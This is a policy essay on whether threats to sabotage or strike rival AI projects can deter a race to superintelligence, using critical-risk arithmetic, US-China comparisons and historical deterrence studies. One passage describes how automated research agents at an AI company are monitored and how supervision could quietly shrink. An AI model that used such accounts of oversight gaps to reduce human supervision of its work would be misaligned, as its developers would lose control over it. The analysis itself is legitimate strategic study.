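A government that fails to enforce a red line might lose less credibility if the line was vague. Suppose the target thinks the threatener is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute. If the line is clear, a resolute government attacks after 90% of breaches and an irresolute one after 10%, so the target expects an attack with a probability of 50%. After one unpunished breach, it sees only a 10% chance that the threatener is resolute and an 18% chance of an attack next time. If the line is vague, even a resolute government might decide that the act didn't count, so suppose it attacks after only half of breaches, while an irresolute one still attacks after 10%. The target then initially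 expects an attack with a probability of 30%, and one unpunished breach lowers this only to 24%. The vague line therefore deters more than the clear one after a failure to act, but less at the start, when the threatener most needs it to work.

Vagueness did not save Obama much embarrassment, though. He left himself room to ignore a small chemical attack and never promised a military response, but his critics treated his words as a plain promise to use force. A president who spoke vaguely about superintelligence could be embarrassed in the same way.

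A government can also be clear about the trigger and vague about the response. American policy on Taiwan, which MIRI uses as an example of deterrence, works roughly like this. The line is clearly a Chinese attack, but Washington won't say whether it would fight. A government could say how large a data centre must be before it needs foreign inspectors, and leave open whether it would answer a violation with sanctions, sabotage or missiles. Both sides would then know when the line had been crossed, and the government could respond without starting a war. But if it chose sanctions the first time, the target would have less reason to fear missiles after a second violation.

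## Whether the leading or the trailing AI power would risk more

When two nuclear-armed states confront each other, either can do the other unacceptable harm, so the one with stronger forces may still lose. The side that cares more about the outcome may accept more danger and hold out longer. Strategists call the two sides' relative determination the balance of resolve. In a crisis over AI, the trailing power may fear domination, while the leading power wants to keep its advantage, and either could be more determined.

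### The critical-risk formula

Daniel Ellsberg proposed a way to measure resolve in another of his 1959 lectures, "The Theory and Practice of Blackmail", and Glenn Snyder later applied it to international crises. A side's critical risk is the highest chance of war it will accept rather than concede:

critical risk = (value of winning − value of conceding) / (value of winning − value of war)

If the chance of war is p, the expected value of standing firm is p × (value of war) + (1 − p) × (value of winning). The result of conceding is known in advance. The critical risk is the value of p at which standing firm and conceding are equally good.

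Suppose each side values winning at 0 and war at −100. The trailing power wins if the leading power's project stops, and it values letting the project finish at −60, so it would accept up to a 60% chance of war to stop it. The leading power wins if its project continues, and it values halting at −30, so it would accept up to a 30% chance of war to continue. If both know these figures and the crisis carries a 40% risk of war, the leading power halts its project even if it has the better army.

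No sensible leader would accept a 60% chance of nuclear war over a data centre. If war is valued at −1,000 instead, the critical risk falls to 6% for the trailing power and 3% for the leading power. The trailing power still accepts twice the risk, and a 5% chance of war is enough to make the leading power stop.

### What the trailing power has at stake

China would have good reason to fear what the United States might do with a decisive advantage. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes tried to overthrow governments it thought threatened its core interests, and that any promise of restraint would be hard to enforce once no other country could put pressure on the United States. He suggests that Washington could write a safeguard into the rules its AI models follow, so that they would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a model without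 the safeguard. But he thinks Washington may be reluctant to accept such a strict limit.

Chinese leaders might also conclude that they could tolerate American superiority. Delaney points out that subduing China could do the United States more harm than good, especially if some Chinese warheads survived to threaten American cities. Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state can resist coercion by raising the risk of nuclear war if it considers the issue important enough. If this reassured Chinese leaders, they might value conceding at −20, and their critical risk would fall to 20%, below the leading power's 30%.

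Whether −20 or −60 is the right value depends largely on whether AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence. If it could, countries would take great risks to keep their ability to threaten a nuclear strike, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Chinese leaders would have to choose between the two values before anyone knew whether AGI could overcome deterrence.

### What the leading power has at stake

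Delaney doubts that American voters care much about gaining a decisive advantage, and thinks a settlement that left both countries intact could meet most American goals. The US government might also avoid looking weak by saying it had slowed down because of its own safety concerns. These are reasons to keep the loss from halting near −30.

An attack on American soil could change that, because a strike meant to show China's resolve could also increase America's. Halting a project might look like a cautious policy before the attack, but it would look like surrender after missiles had killed engineers in Texas. If the attack raised America's loss from halting from 30 to 50, its critical risk would rise from 30% to 50%.

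The figure of −30 also depends on China stopping its own work. If Americans expected China to continue and overtake them, halting might be worth −70. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably agree to limit its own AI, and that if it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead, the United States would probably escalate. So a trailing power that wants its threat to work should offer to stop its own AI development too.

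The leading power might also expect to suffer less in a war because it has stronger forces. The United States has several thousand nuclear warheads and China several hundred. China would have particular trouble keeping a missile strike on an American data centre limited. It built its intercontinental missiles to carry nuclear warheads, so American commanders might think the incoming missile was nuclear.

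| Power and its beliefs | Value of conceding | Value of war | Critical risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trailing, fears domination | −60 | −100 | 60% |
| Trailing, trusts its nuclear weapons to protect it | −20 | −100 | 20% |
| Leading, expects both sides to halt | −30 | −100 | 30% |
| Leading, expects to be overtaken if it halts | −70 | −100 | 70% |
| Leading, expects both to halt and war to hurt it less | −30 | −60 | 50% |

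Each side could also believe it was defending itself. A RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman and colleagues called threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the bid for dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. If both governments believed they were the defender, each would expect the other to back down.

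### The target's counter-threat

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem for MAIM's credibility is that the target of a threatened attack can threaten to retaliate, which could deter the attack. They describe an alternative strategy in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation, hardens its AI projects and makes its progress hard to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines and agreed steps of escalation. The defender of MAIM who commented on their article calls a threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening", and considers it plausible but destabilising.

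American nuclear policy does not rule out such a threat. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which Wildeford and Delaney cite, said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* notes that this was a change from the 2010 review. The 2018 review's examples include attacks on civilian infrastructure, which could cover a large data centre, though it does not mention AI projects. It also says the United States should "retain some ambiguity" about what would lead to a nuclear response, and the Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) supports this position.

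That policy still appears to be in force. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no formal new posture review and thought the existing policy was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. On 5 August Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, confirmed that the policy would stay the same (Liang, 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*). They also previewed a separate review of nuclear strategy that will recommend more options for limited nuclear strikes. On 24 November two senators asked for a classified briefing on that review, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*.

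China's official policy weakens its nuclear counter-threat. In its 2019 defence white paper, excerpted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), China promises never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". Taken literally, this means the United States could destroy a Chinese data centre with conventional missiles and face only conventional or cyber retaliation. But an American president might not trust the promise, and China can reach American bases in Asia with conventional missiles.

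Schelling's problem also applies to the counter-threat, because once its data centre is in ruins, the target gains nothing by starting a nuclear war. Arguing for the development of smaller nuclear options, Colby said in August that using America's large ones could have consequences far out of proportion to the dispute, and that political leaders would more likely refuse to use them. If he is right, an American threat to respond to the loss of a data centre with a large nuclear attack is hard to believe.

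Mueller thinks nuclear threats still have some effect, because leaders take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously. He adds that nobody, perhaps not even the target, knows in advance how limited or ambiguous an attack must be to avoid nuclear retaliation. Cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage are the least likely to provoke it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that "MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation". In their account, a state disrupts a rival's project because it sees the project as an imminent threat, much as the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and deterrence can work even if nobody can trace the sabotage. This is a fair answer to critics who say MAIM lacks the assured retaliation of mutual assured destruction. But it doesn't address retaliation by the target, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Their point about attribution helps more, because the target's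 threat to retaliate should deter missile strikes much better than hidden sabotage.

### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller groups the target's options into three strategies. The first, "protect and preempt", aims to make an attack likely to fail. The target can intercept attacks, hide important sites, strengthen its data centres and spread the work across several places. It could also destroy the rival's means of attack first, but that might start the war it was trying to avoid.

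The second is "threaten and respond". Mueller warns that threatening equal damage may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it might accept the exchange. If China values the American project's destruction at 60 and loses data centres worth 20 in return, it is still 40 better off. The target would have to threaten something more valuable than the attacker's AI industry, which makes the threat harder to believe. The target could also put its data centres near cities to make an attack more likely to escalate, though MAIM's supporters recommend building them away from cities.

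The third, "reassure and reward", makes leaving the project alone more attractive. Possible measures include joint AI development, technology exchanges between companies and greater transparency. In the formula, these would make conceding less bad for the trailing power. If they raised the value of conceding from −60 to −25, China's critical risk would drop from 60% to 25%. But Mueller cautions that reputations change slowly and that rivals tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions.

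The target can't both protect its data centres fully and leave them vulnerable to reassure its rival. Mueller recommends better ways to identify attackers, which would support retaliation without threatening anyone. He also advises a government that is ahead to avoid overselling the military power of AGI, though he admits that AI companies have strong reasons to oversell it and more influence on public opinion than the government does.

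### Nuclear superiority and crisis outcomes

Two studies published in the same journal in 2013 reached different conclusions about whether nuclear strength helps states win crises. Matthew Kroenig examined 52 observations of crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to achieve its goals. His explanation, which fits the formula, is that a state with more warheads expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and so accepts a higher risk. He also found some evidence that the stakes matter, which he measured by comparing how close each state was to the place in dispute. By that measure, a state defending a data centre on its own soil has the advantage, although superintelligence would threaten a rival at any distance.

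Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that those from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. They argue that such threats work best when the threatener can seize what is in dispute or carry out the threat with little harm to itself, and that nuclear weapons are poor tools for either. A cyberattack would harm the attacker less than a nuclear strike would, and stealing a model comes close to seizing what is in dispute.

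The studies can both be right, because they cover different cases. Kroenig looked only at nuclear-armed opponents, while many of the targets in Sechser and Fuhrmann's study had no nuclear weapons. Demanding that a rival stop an AI project is compellence, so Sechser and Fuhrmann's result is more relevant to the country making the threat. Kroenig controlled for conventional strength, but his small sample makes it hard to separate the effect of a larger arsenal from other advantages. Together, the studies give an American president little reason to expect that having more warheads would make China abandon an AI project it considered vital.

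### Who leads in 2026

The United States leads China, but measurements of the gap vary. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also puts the lag at six to seven months.

Estimates of the gap in test scores vary more. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. But in late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one, a gap of about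 28%. Those scores came from the research firm Artificial Analysis, which had recently added tests on which Chinese models did worse. Percentages depend heavily on the choice of tests, so the lag in months is probably the better guide.

The difference in computing power is much larger. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

On these figures, one would expect China to threaten the United States rather than the reverse. Some of the public discussion in 2026 has been about the opposite case, with the CNAS report considering American intervention against a Chinese AGI project.

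### How the gap changes the danger

A six-month lag gives China little reason to fight if progress stays steady. Chinese leaders who expected to have the same systems half a year later might value conceding at −10 and accept only a 10% risk of war. Similarly, under the strike inequality, if the short lag cuts the convinced leader's estimate of the chance of disaster from 0.7 to 0.2, his gain from striking falls from 35 to 10, less than the 12 he would lose by striking.

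A narrow gap also makes it more dangerous for the United States to halt alone, because China could overtake it sooner. With a narrow gap, China would be less likely to attack, and the United States would be less likely to give way if threatened.

That danger may be smaller than Americans think. Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, and ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't. An American slowdown would therefore slow them too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. That conclusion applies to a partial slowdown, and a complete halt lasting years would be much riskier.

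A larger lead might not reassure American leaders either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that none of the people she asked in Washington had a clear answer to how far ahead would be far enough. She argues that fear of China influences their judgement more than benchmarks do. If both governments believed they were losing, both might value conceding at −60, and neither would back down until the chance of war exceeded 60%.

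The lag could matter much more if AI systems took over AI research. If they made progress ten times as fast, a six-month head start would equal five years of progress at today's pace. America's advantage in computing power would also let it run many more AI researchers. Chinese leaders who saw this coming might move from −10 to −60 before the measured gap widened.

Tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, together with defences against copying American models, could also increase China's lag to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that a larger lead would give democracies more room to slow down safely. A larger lead would also give China more reason to attack if the United States did not slow down.

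China could take the lead if the United States halted alone, or if Chinese researchers found a method that needed less computing power. The United States would then be the trailing power, and it would fear domination while having the stronger forces. If it valued conceding at −60 and war at −80, its critical risk would be 75%. China has officially ruled out using nuclear weapons first. An American threat against a leading Chinese project would therefore probably be more credible than a Chinese threat against a leading American one.

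Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects, because it can't compete in AI itself. Russia also has about as many nuclear warheads as the United States, and a narrow gap between American and Chinese models would do little to reassure it.

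## Why a rival would test a threat it doubts

The target of a threat can stop its AI project, or carry on and find out whether the threatener meant what it said. Doubt is the obvious reason to carry on, but a target that fully believes the threat may also do so if it expects to lose no more from an attack than from stopping.

### The target's choice

A simple rule, offered only as an illustration, describes this decision. The target should continue if

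p < G / (d × G + K)

where

- p is the chance, as the target sees it, that the threatener carries out the threat
- G is what the target gains by finishing the project
- d is the share of that gain that a strike would destroy
- K is any further harm, such as deaths, lost trade or a wider war.

If the target stops, it gets 0. If it continues and no attack comes, it gains G. If it continues and is attacked, it keeps (1 − d) × G and loses K. On average, continuing is therefore worth G − p × (d × G + K), which is positive whenever p is below the threshold. The table uses G = 100.

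| What the strike does | d | K | Target continues if p is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Destroys the project and nothing else | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Destroys the project and some costly equipment | 1 | 25 | 0.8 |
| Destroys half the gain and does much wider harm | 0.5 | 150 | 0.5 |
| Causes a short delay | 0.2 | 5 | 4, so it always continues |

In the first row, the target continues unless it is certain of an attack, and even then it loses nothing by continuing. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) makes this objection to MAIM. It argues that a state would suffer essentially the same harm, "loss of the program", whether it halted or was attacked, so even a believable threat might not deter it.

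The objection is a little too strong. A state that halts a dangerous project still has its chips, buildings and engineers, and can use them for ordinary AI services, so the second row is more realistic than the first. But even in the second row, the target stops only if p exceeds 0.8. To lower that threshold, the threatener has to raise K, as in the third row, where the threshold is 0.5. Raising K means adding punishment to denial, which makes the threat harder to believe.

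The last row better matches the sabotage that leaders seem most likely to order. An American president who accepted Delaney's 42% chance that Chinese attacks would cause a delay of at least six months might still continue, because a six-month delay destroys little of the gain.

### Slowing a project without stopping it

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. If rivals reserve their worst threats for the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, the state has a reason to choose a safer method. It also has to spend money on protection instead of research. If it fortifies its project and refuses all talks, other governments learn that its intentions are hostile.

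The claim about methods holds even in the first row of the table. Suppose an intelligence recursion would gain the target 100 and carries a 60% chance of attack, while a slower method under human direction would gain it 70 and carries a 10% chance. The recursion is worth 40 on average and the slower method is worth 63, so the target switches methods, although no threat could have made it stop altogether. The threat works only if the threatener can tell the two methods apart and leaves the slower one alone.

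The claim about protection is weaker. Fortifying a data centre costs money, but it also lowers d, which makes the target less likely to stop. A project that rivals have only slowed may also still produce superintelligence, whereas the original forecast was that no great power would try to build superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that threats could do more than slow AI down. Better algorithms and chips don't depend on any one data centre, and over time they reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Eventually a developer might surpass today's most advanced AI without a large site that anyone could bomb. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think the delay could be valuable, because it would give researchers time to make AI safer.

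### Testing as a way of learning

A target that isn't sure what to believe can take a small step over the line and watch the response. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the threatener is resolute. A resolute threatener would answer a small step 60% of the time, and an irresolute one never would. If nothing happens, the chance that the threatener is resolute falls to

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%

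After a second unanswered step it falls to about 6%.

Testing can be worthwhile even for a target that would otherwise obey. Let d be 0.5 and K be 400, and suppose a resolute threatener would certainly strike a project that went ahead in full. Going ahead without a test is worth 100 − 0.3 × 450, or −35, so a target that doesn't test stops and gets 0. If the target tests first, the threatener responds with probability 18%, doing damage of, say, 20, and the target then stops. The other 82% of the time, the threatener does not respond and the target goes ahead. Testing first is therefore worth about 24 on average. The threat would have worked if the target had been forced to choose between stopping and going ahead in full, but it fails because the target can try a small step first.

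The target may mistake the silence for proof of weakness, though. If a resolute threatener would answer only 10% of such small steps, one unanswered step lowers the estimated probability that the threatener is resolute from 30% to just 28%. The threatener may also have missed the step. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's supporters admit.

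A threatener that knows the target is watching has a reason to respond early, before its reputation suffers. But a low-risk response isn't very convincing. If an irresolute government would also respond to a small step 30% of the time, perhaps with some minor malware, then a response raises the target's estimate that the threatener is resolute only from 30% to 46%. The target learns more from a response that an irresolute government would be afraid to make, but such responses are more dangerous.

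### Salami tactics

A target can also cross the line in small steps, the same salami tactics Western governments used when they armed Ukraine. Schelling's example in *Arms and Influence* was a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades without going deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

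Suppose a rival's project has ten steps, each of which adds 6 to the harm the threatener expects, and attacking would do the threatener 12 in harm. If the threatener's leader considers each step separately, he never attacks, because 6 is less than 12, and he ends up suffering 60. A leader who looked ahead would attack after the first step, since the nine remaining steps would add 54. So salami tactics work against a leader who hopes that each step is the last, or who can't persuade his advisers and allies that more will follow. They work especially well when the early steps look harmless, because an attack at that stage would prevent the most harm but be hardest to justify.

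Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and sees no obvious threshold at which a state would attack. Figures from the leading American companies fit that description fairly well.

### How far AI research has been automated

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure is based on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (close collaboration) or above, and none was at AL5.

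Claude agents made these ratings. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (Vlădescu, 2026) relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the method. One agent searched internal messages and documents and found about 15,000 tasks, another investigated how staff and AI had done them, and a third scored the AI's share of the work. A government would be unwise to start a war because of a suspected system's rating of its own work.

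OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its progress update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI adds that people remain central to the work, and that its reporting doesn't mean it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement. It defines recursive self-improvement as the process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI. That process has already begun, but an intelligence recursion, which requires full autonomy, has not.

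METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, recently spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR found that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3 times as fast and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that percentage from the public version, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

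Anthropic has defined its own threshold, which is reached when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said it had not reached this threshold. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, then AI alone has raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times what it was, just short of the threshold, but METR's range extends well above and below it. Investigators with privileged access for 11 weeks could not say for certain whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service would normally know much less.

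### At which step a threatener would act

A government that wanted to stop this process by force would have to choose a stage.

| Stage | Reached by late 2026? | Difficulty with attacking then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI writes most of a developer's code | Yes, at Anthropic | Looks like ordinary software work |
| AI leads a quarter of the research | Yes, at Anthropic | People still supervise it |
| AI leads most of the research | Not known | The change from a quarter to most is gradual |
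| AI does some research with no human involved | Not at Anthropic as of August | Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone is supervising |
| Thousands of AIs do all the research | Not known | The developer may soon be too far ahead |

The last stage is the red line that Hendrycks proposes. Part of it is already in place. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The work is not yet fully automated, but full automation could arrive without any new building or visible burst of activity. According to Mint, software checks every action the agents take, and a person reviews only about 50 of the most worrying cases a week. Anthropic's engineers also direct and review the work in other ways. But a developer could gradually reduce that supervision while still describing the work as AL4.

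No government is publicly known to have threatened an attack over any of these figures. Expert advice has been milder. In Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), RAND researcher Rachel Steratore says that now is the time to prepare. Washington and Beijing have let the first two stages pass, but this is only weak evidence about what they would do later, because neither had declared a red line at either stage.

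A threatener would probably begin with spying and quiet sabotage at one of the middle stages and put off any decision about missiles until something dramatic happened, such as a plan to remove human supervision leaking or an AI system causing serious damage. A developer that avoided such events could then make a lot of progress without prompting that decision. The threatener could instead tie its threat to the published percentages, such as by declaring that it would not tolerate any work at AL5. But companies publish these numbers voluntarily, and the threat would give them a reason to stop publishing them.

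### Why a state might defy a threat it believes

The calculation so far assumes that the target gets 0 by stopping, but it may expect worse. If the value of stopping is S, the target continues when p is below (G − S) / (d × G + K). In the example where d is 0.5 and K is 150, the threshold was 0.5. If the target thinks that stopping would let its rival build superintelligence first, and values that outcome at −60, the threshold rises to 0.8. At −100 the threshold reaches 1, and the target continues however likely an attack is.

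The target therefore needs two assurances: that the threatener will spare it if it stops developing AI, and that the threatener will stop too. The second assurance is especially hard to give in AI, because software research leaves few traces and the threatener is probably a competitor.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs for an AI race show how much the second assurance matters. They argue that AGI is less likely to bring world domination than advocates of racing suppose, and adjust the payoffs accordingly. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A country that is sure its rival will hold back therefore loses nothing by doing the same. But if it sees even a small chance that the rival will race, racing is the better choice on these numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that restraint makes the rival less likely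 to race, and that countries can verify and enforce an agreement. They admit that there are few concrete proposals for strong enough enforcement.

AI companies face the same difficulty. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, proposed that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic said that the leading developers would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called this "literally impossible". If companies would want such proof before agreeing to a voluntary pause, a government would surely want it before giving in to a threat.

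Hendrycks and Khoja reverse this argument. They argue that wary rivals wouldn't accept a voluntary halt unless someone could detect and stop violations, so the threat of sabotage could make an agreement enforceable. They suggest starting with spying and sabotage, and later adding devices that verify the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. This is a plausible route to an agreement, but it doesn't help a target that has to decide before the inspections exist.

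A target may also resist because it fears further demands. If it stops one training run under pressure, the threatener learns that pressure works, and might next demand inspections and then the chips. Each concession could also leave the target weaker against the next demand, particularly if the threatener continued its own research. Libya agreed in 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. After NATO began bombing Muammar Gaddafi's forces in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been an "invasion tactic". A threatener can reduce this fear by listing all its demands at the start, but AI changes so quickly that a list written this year might not cover next year's dangers.

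### Companies that act before governments decide

The rule also treats the target as a single decision-maker, although a threat may be addressed to a government while a company decides what to build. The company would gain much of the benefit from finishing, but much of the harm from an attack would fall on other people. Suppose the company would suffer only 30 of the further harm of 150. Its threshold is then 100 / (50 + 30), or 1.25, which is above 1, so it would continue even if it were certain of an attack, whereas its government would stop.

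Companies also have commercial reasons to move quickly. Anthropic told investors that using Claude to build the next Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development", according to a filing for its planned share sale quoted in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that using AI to build AI could pose a considerable safety risk, but said it expected its investments in safety to let it manage that risk while relying on Claude much more. A company that has told investors its development is accelerating would be reluctant to slow down because of a foreign government's warning.

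A company whose staff might die in an attack may be more cautious than the arithmetic implies, and its government can order it to stop. But the government has to know what the company is doing, decide that the threat is serious and issue the order in time. Vlădescu reports that Jack Clark recently moved his forecast for AI that builds its own successor from the end of 2028 to 2027. If he is right, governments would have less time to act. A company could cross another country's red line before its own government had discussed whether to respect that line.

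### Mazarr's alternative

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr had other objections to MAIM, which Mazarr summarises in a later essay. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also prevent the attack, so a believable threat gives the target a reason to hurry. And if each side watched for the other to reach a point that nobody could identify, the three feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

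Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but threatening to attack could still make those dangers worse.

Mazarr proposes a strategy that he calls Resilient Equilibrium, with four elements:

1. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and show restraint in how they use new AI capabilities.
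2. The United States improves its intelligence on foreign AI, so that it can spot accidents and misuse and work out who is responsible for an attack.
3. It keeps investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind.
4. It makes its AI industry and wider society harder to cripple, by dispersing and defending data centres, protecting infrastructure and preparing to operate during disruptions.

Mazarr regards the fourth as the most important. He thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. In his view, nuclear peace depended on neither superpower being able to win by striking first, because the other could still retaliate. MAIM instead makes striking first the normal response to danger. In the target's rule, Mazarr's strategy lowers both p and d, which makes the target more willing to continue. He accepts this because he doesn't think continuing is usually a reason for war. He expects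 AI to advance unevenly across fields, and its advantages to take years to turn into factories, weapons and tested discoveries, so neither country would face a single moment of defeat.

The promise not to attack has the same weakness as the threat to attack, since a frightened leader could break it. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough, and relies on the other elements to make breaking them unattractive. But some of those elements could undermine the reassurance. Beijing may see heavy investment to avoid falling behind as an attempt to get ahead, and it might see bunkers the same way.

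Whether his strategy is safer than MAIM depends mostly on how gradual AI progress is. He writes that a single, profound threshold could change his assessment. METR found that progress at one company has doubled in speed within a year, which is some evidence against a slow transition but is still far from an overnight leap. Restraint is also less useful when a rival is losing control of its own AI. Better intelligence might reveal the danger and resilience might limit the damage, but a country that had promised never to attack the project would have to persuade its rival to shut the project down.

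## What decided past deterrence crises

Political scientists have compared past crises to find out why some threats stopped a rival and others failed. Most studied immediate deterrence, in which one state has already made a specific challenge and another answers it with a threat. General deterrence works earlier, by discouraging the challenge itself, so it leaves much less evidence.

### Huth and Russett's cases

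Huth and Russett's *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984) covers 54 cases from 1900 to 1980 in which a challenger threatened a state (the protégé) and a defender threatened to fight on the protégé's behalf. Huth and Russett counted deterrence as a failure if the challenger attacked on a significant scale or won substantial concessions under threat of force. Clashes with fewer than about 200 deaths didn't count as attacks.

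In their model, the challenger attacks if

p × F + (1 − p) × G > S

where p is the chance that the defender resists, F is the value to the challenger of fighting the defender, G is the value of winning unopposed, and S is the value of holding back. With made-up values of −60 for F, 40 for G and 0 for S, the challenger attacks if p is below 40%. If the defender moves more troops to the area and F falls to −120, the challenger attacks only if p is below 25%.

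In the historical cases, deterrence was more likely to succeed when the local military balance favoured the defender, and when the defender had close economic and political ties to the state it was protecting. Success was not systematically related to a formal alliance, the overall strategic balance, nuclear weapons, or whether the defender had stood firm in earlier crises.

Paul Huth revised the list to 58 cases for *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988). Deterrence succeeded in 34 of them, or 59%. He again found that forces able to deny the challenger a quick victory helped, and again found no clear effect from nuclear weapons. Defenders also did better if they matched the challenger's military moves without going further, and if they combined firmness in bargaining with some willingness to compromise. Unlike the 1984 study, this one found that past behaviour mattered. Deterrence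 failed more often if the defender had either backed down or refused all compromise in its last confrontation with the same challenger.

The 1984 model predicted 78% of outcomes correctly. The 1988 model predicted 84%, well above the 59% that someone would have got right by predicting success in every case. But Huth estimated the 1988 model from the same 58 cases he tested it on, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

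### Which crises count

Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, reviewed most of these cases and rejected the majority. According to Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, they accepted only ten as real deterrence encounters and at most two of those as successes. They usually rejected a case because they saw too little evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack or that the defender seriously meant to fight.

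One disputed case is Turkey in 1946. The Soviet Union wanted bases on the Turkish Straits, the United States backed Turkey, and no attack came. Huth and Russett counted this as a deterrence case, but Lebow and Stein found no evidence that the Soviets were planning an attack, and cited historians who describe the pressure on Turkey as purely diplomatic. Huth and Russett replied in *Testing Deterrence Theory* (1990) that British intelligence had reported Soviet military movements that March "consistent with a possible intention to use force".

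That is a low standard, because a government can move troops to support its diplomats. But Lebow and Stein's standard is hard to apply, because the challenger's documents are often secret, and Huth and Russett complain that their critics gave no explicit rules for judging intentions. A strict test can also exclude real deterrence successes, since a challenger that gives up early may never draw up the war plans that would prove it was serious.

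A successful threat against an AI project would probably cause the same argument. If China never began an intelligence recursion after an American warning, some Americans would credit the warning, while others would say Chinese companies lacked the chips.

Crises that end in a bargain are also hard to classify. In 1938 the prospect of war with Britain and France helped dissuade Hitler from attacking Czechoslovakia, but the two countries also let him take the Sudetenland. As Fearon points out, they both deterred an attack and made a concession to avoid it. A government's decision to pause its largest AI project in return for better chips would be similarly hard to classify.

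### How crises select the most determined challengers

Fearon argues that both sides in this dispute overlooked how crises begin. A state that expects the defender to fight will challenge it only if very determined, while a less determined state may do so if it expects no resistance. A visible commitment such as an alliance therefore prevents many crises, but those that still happen involve the most determined challengers.

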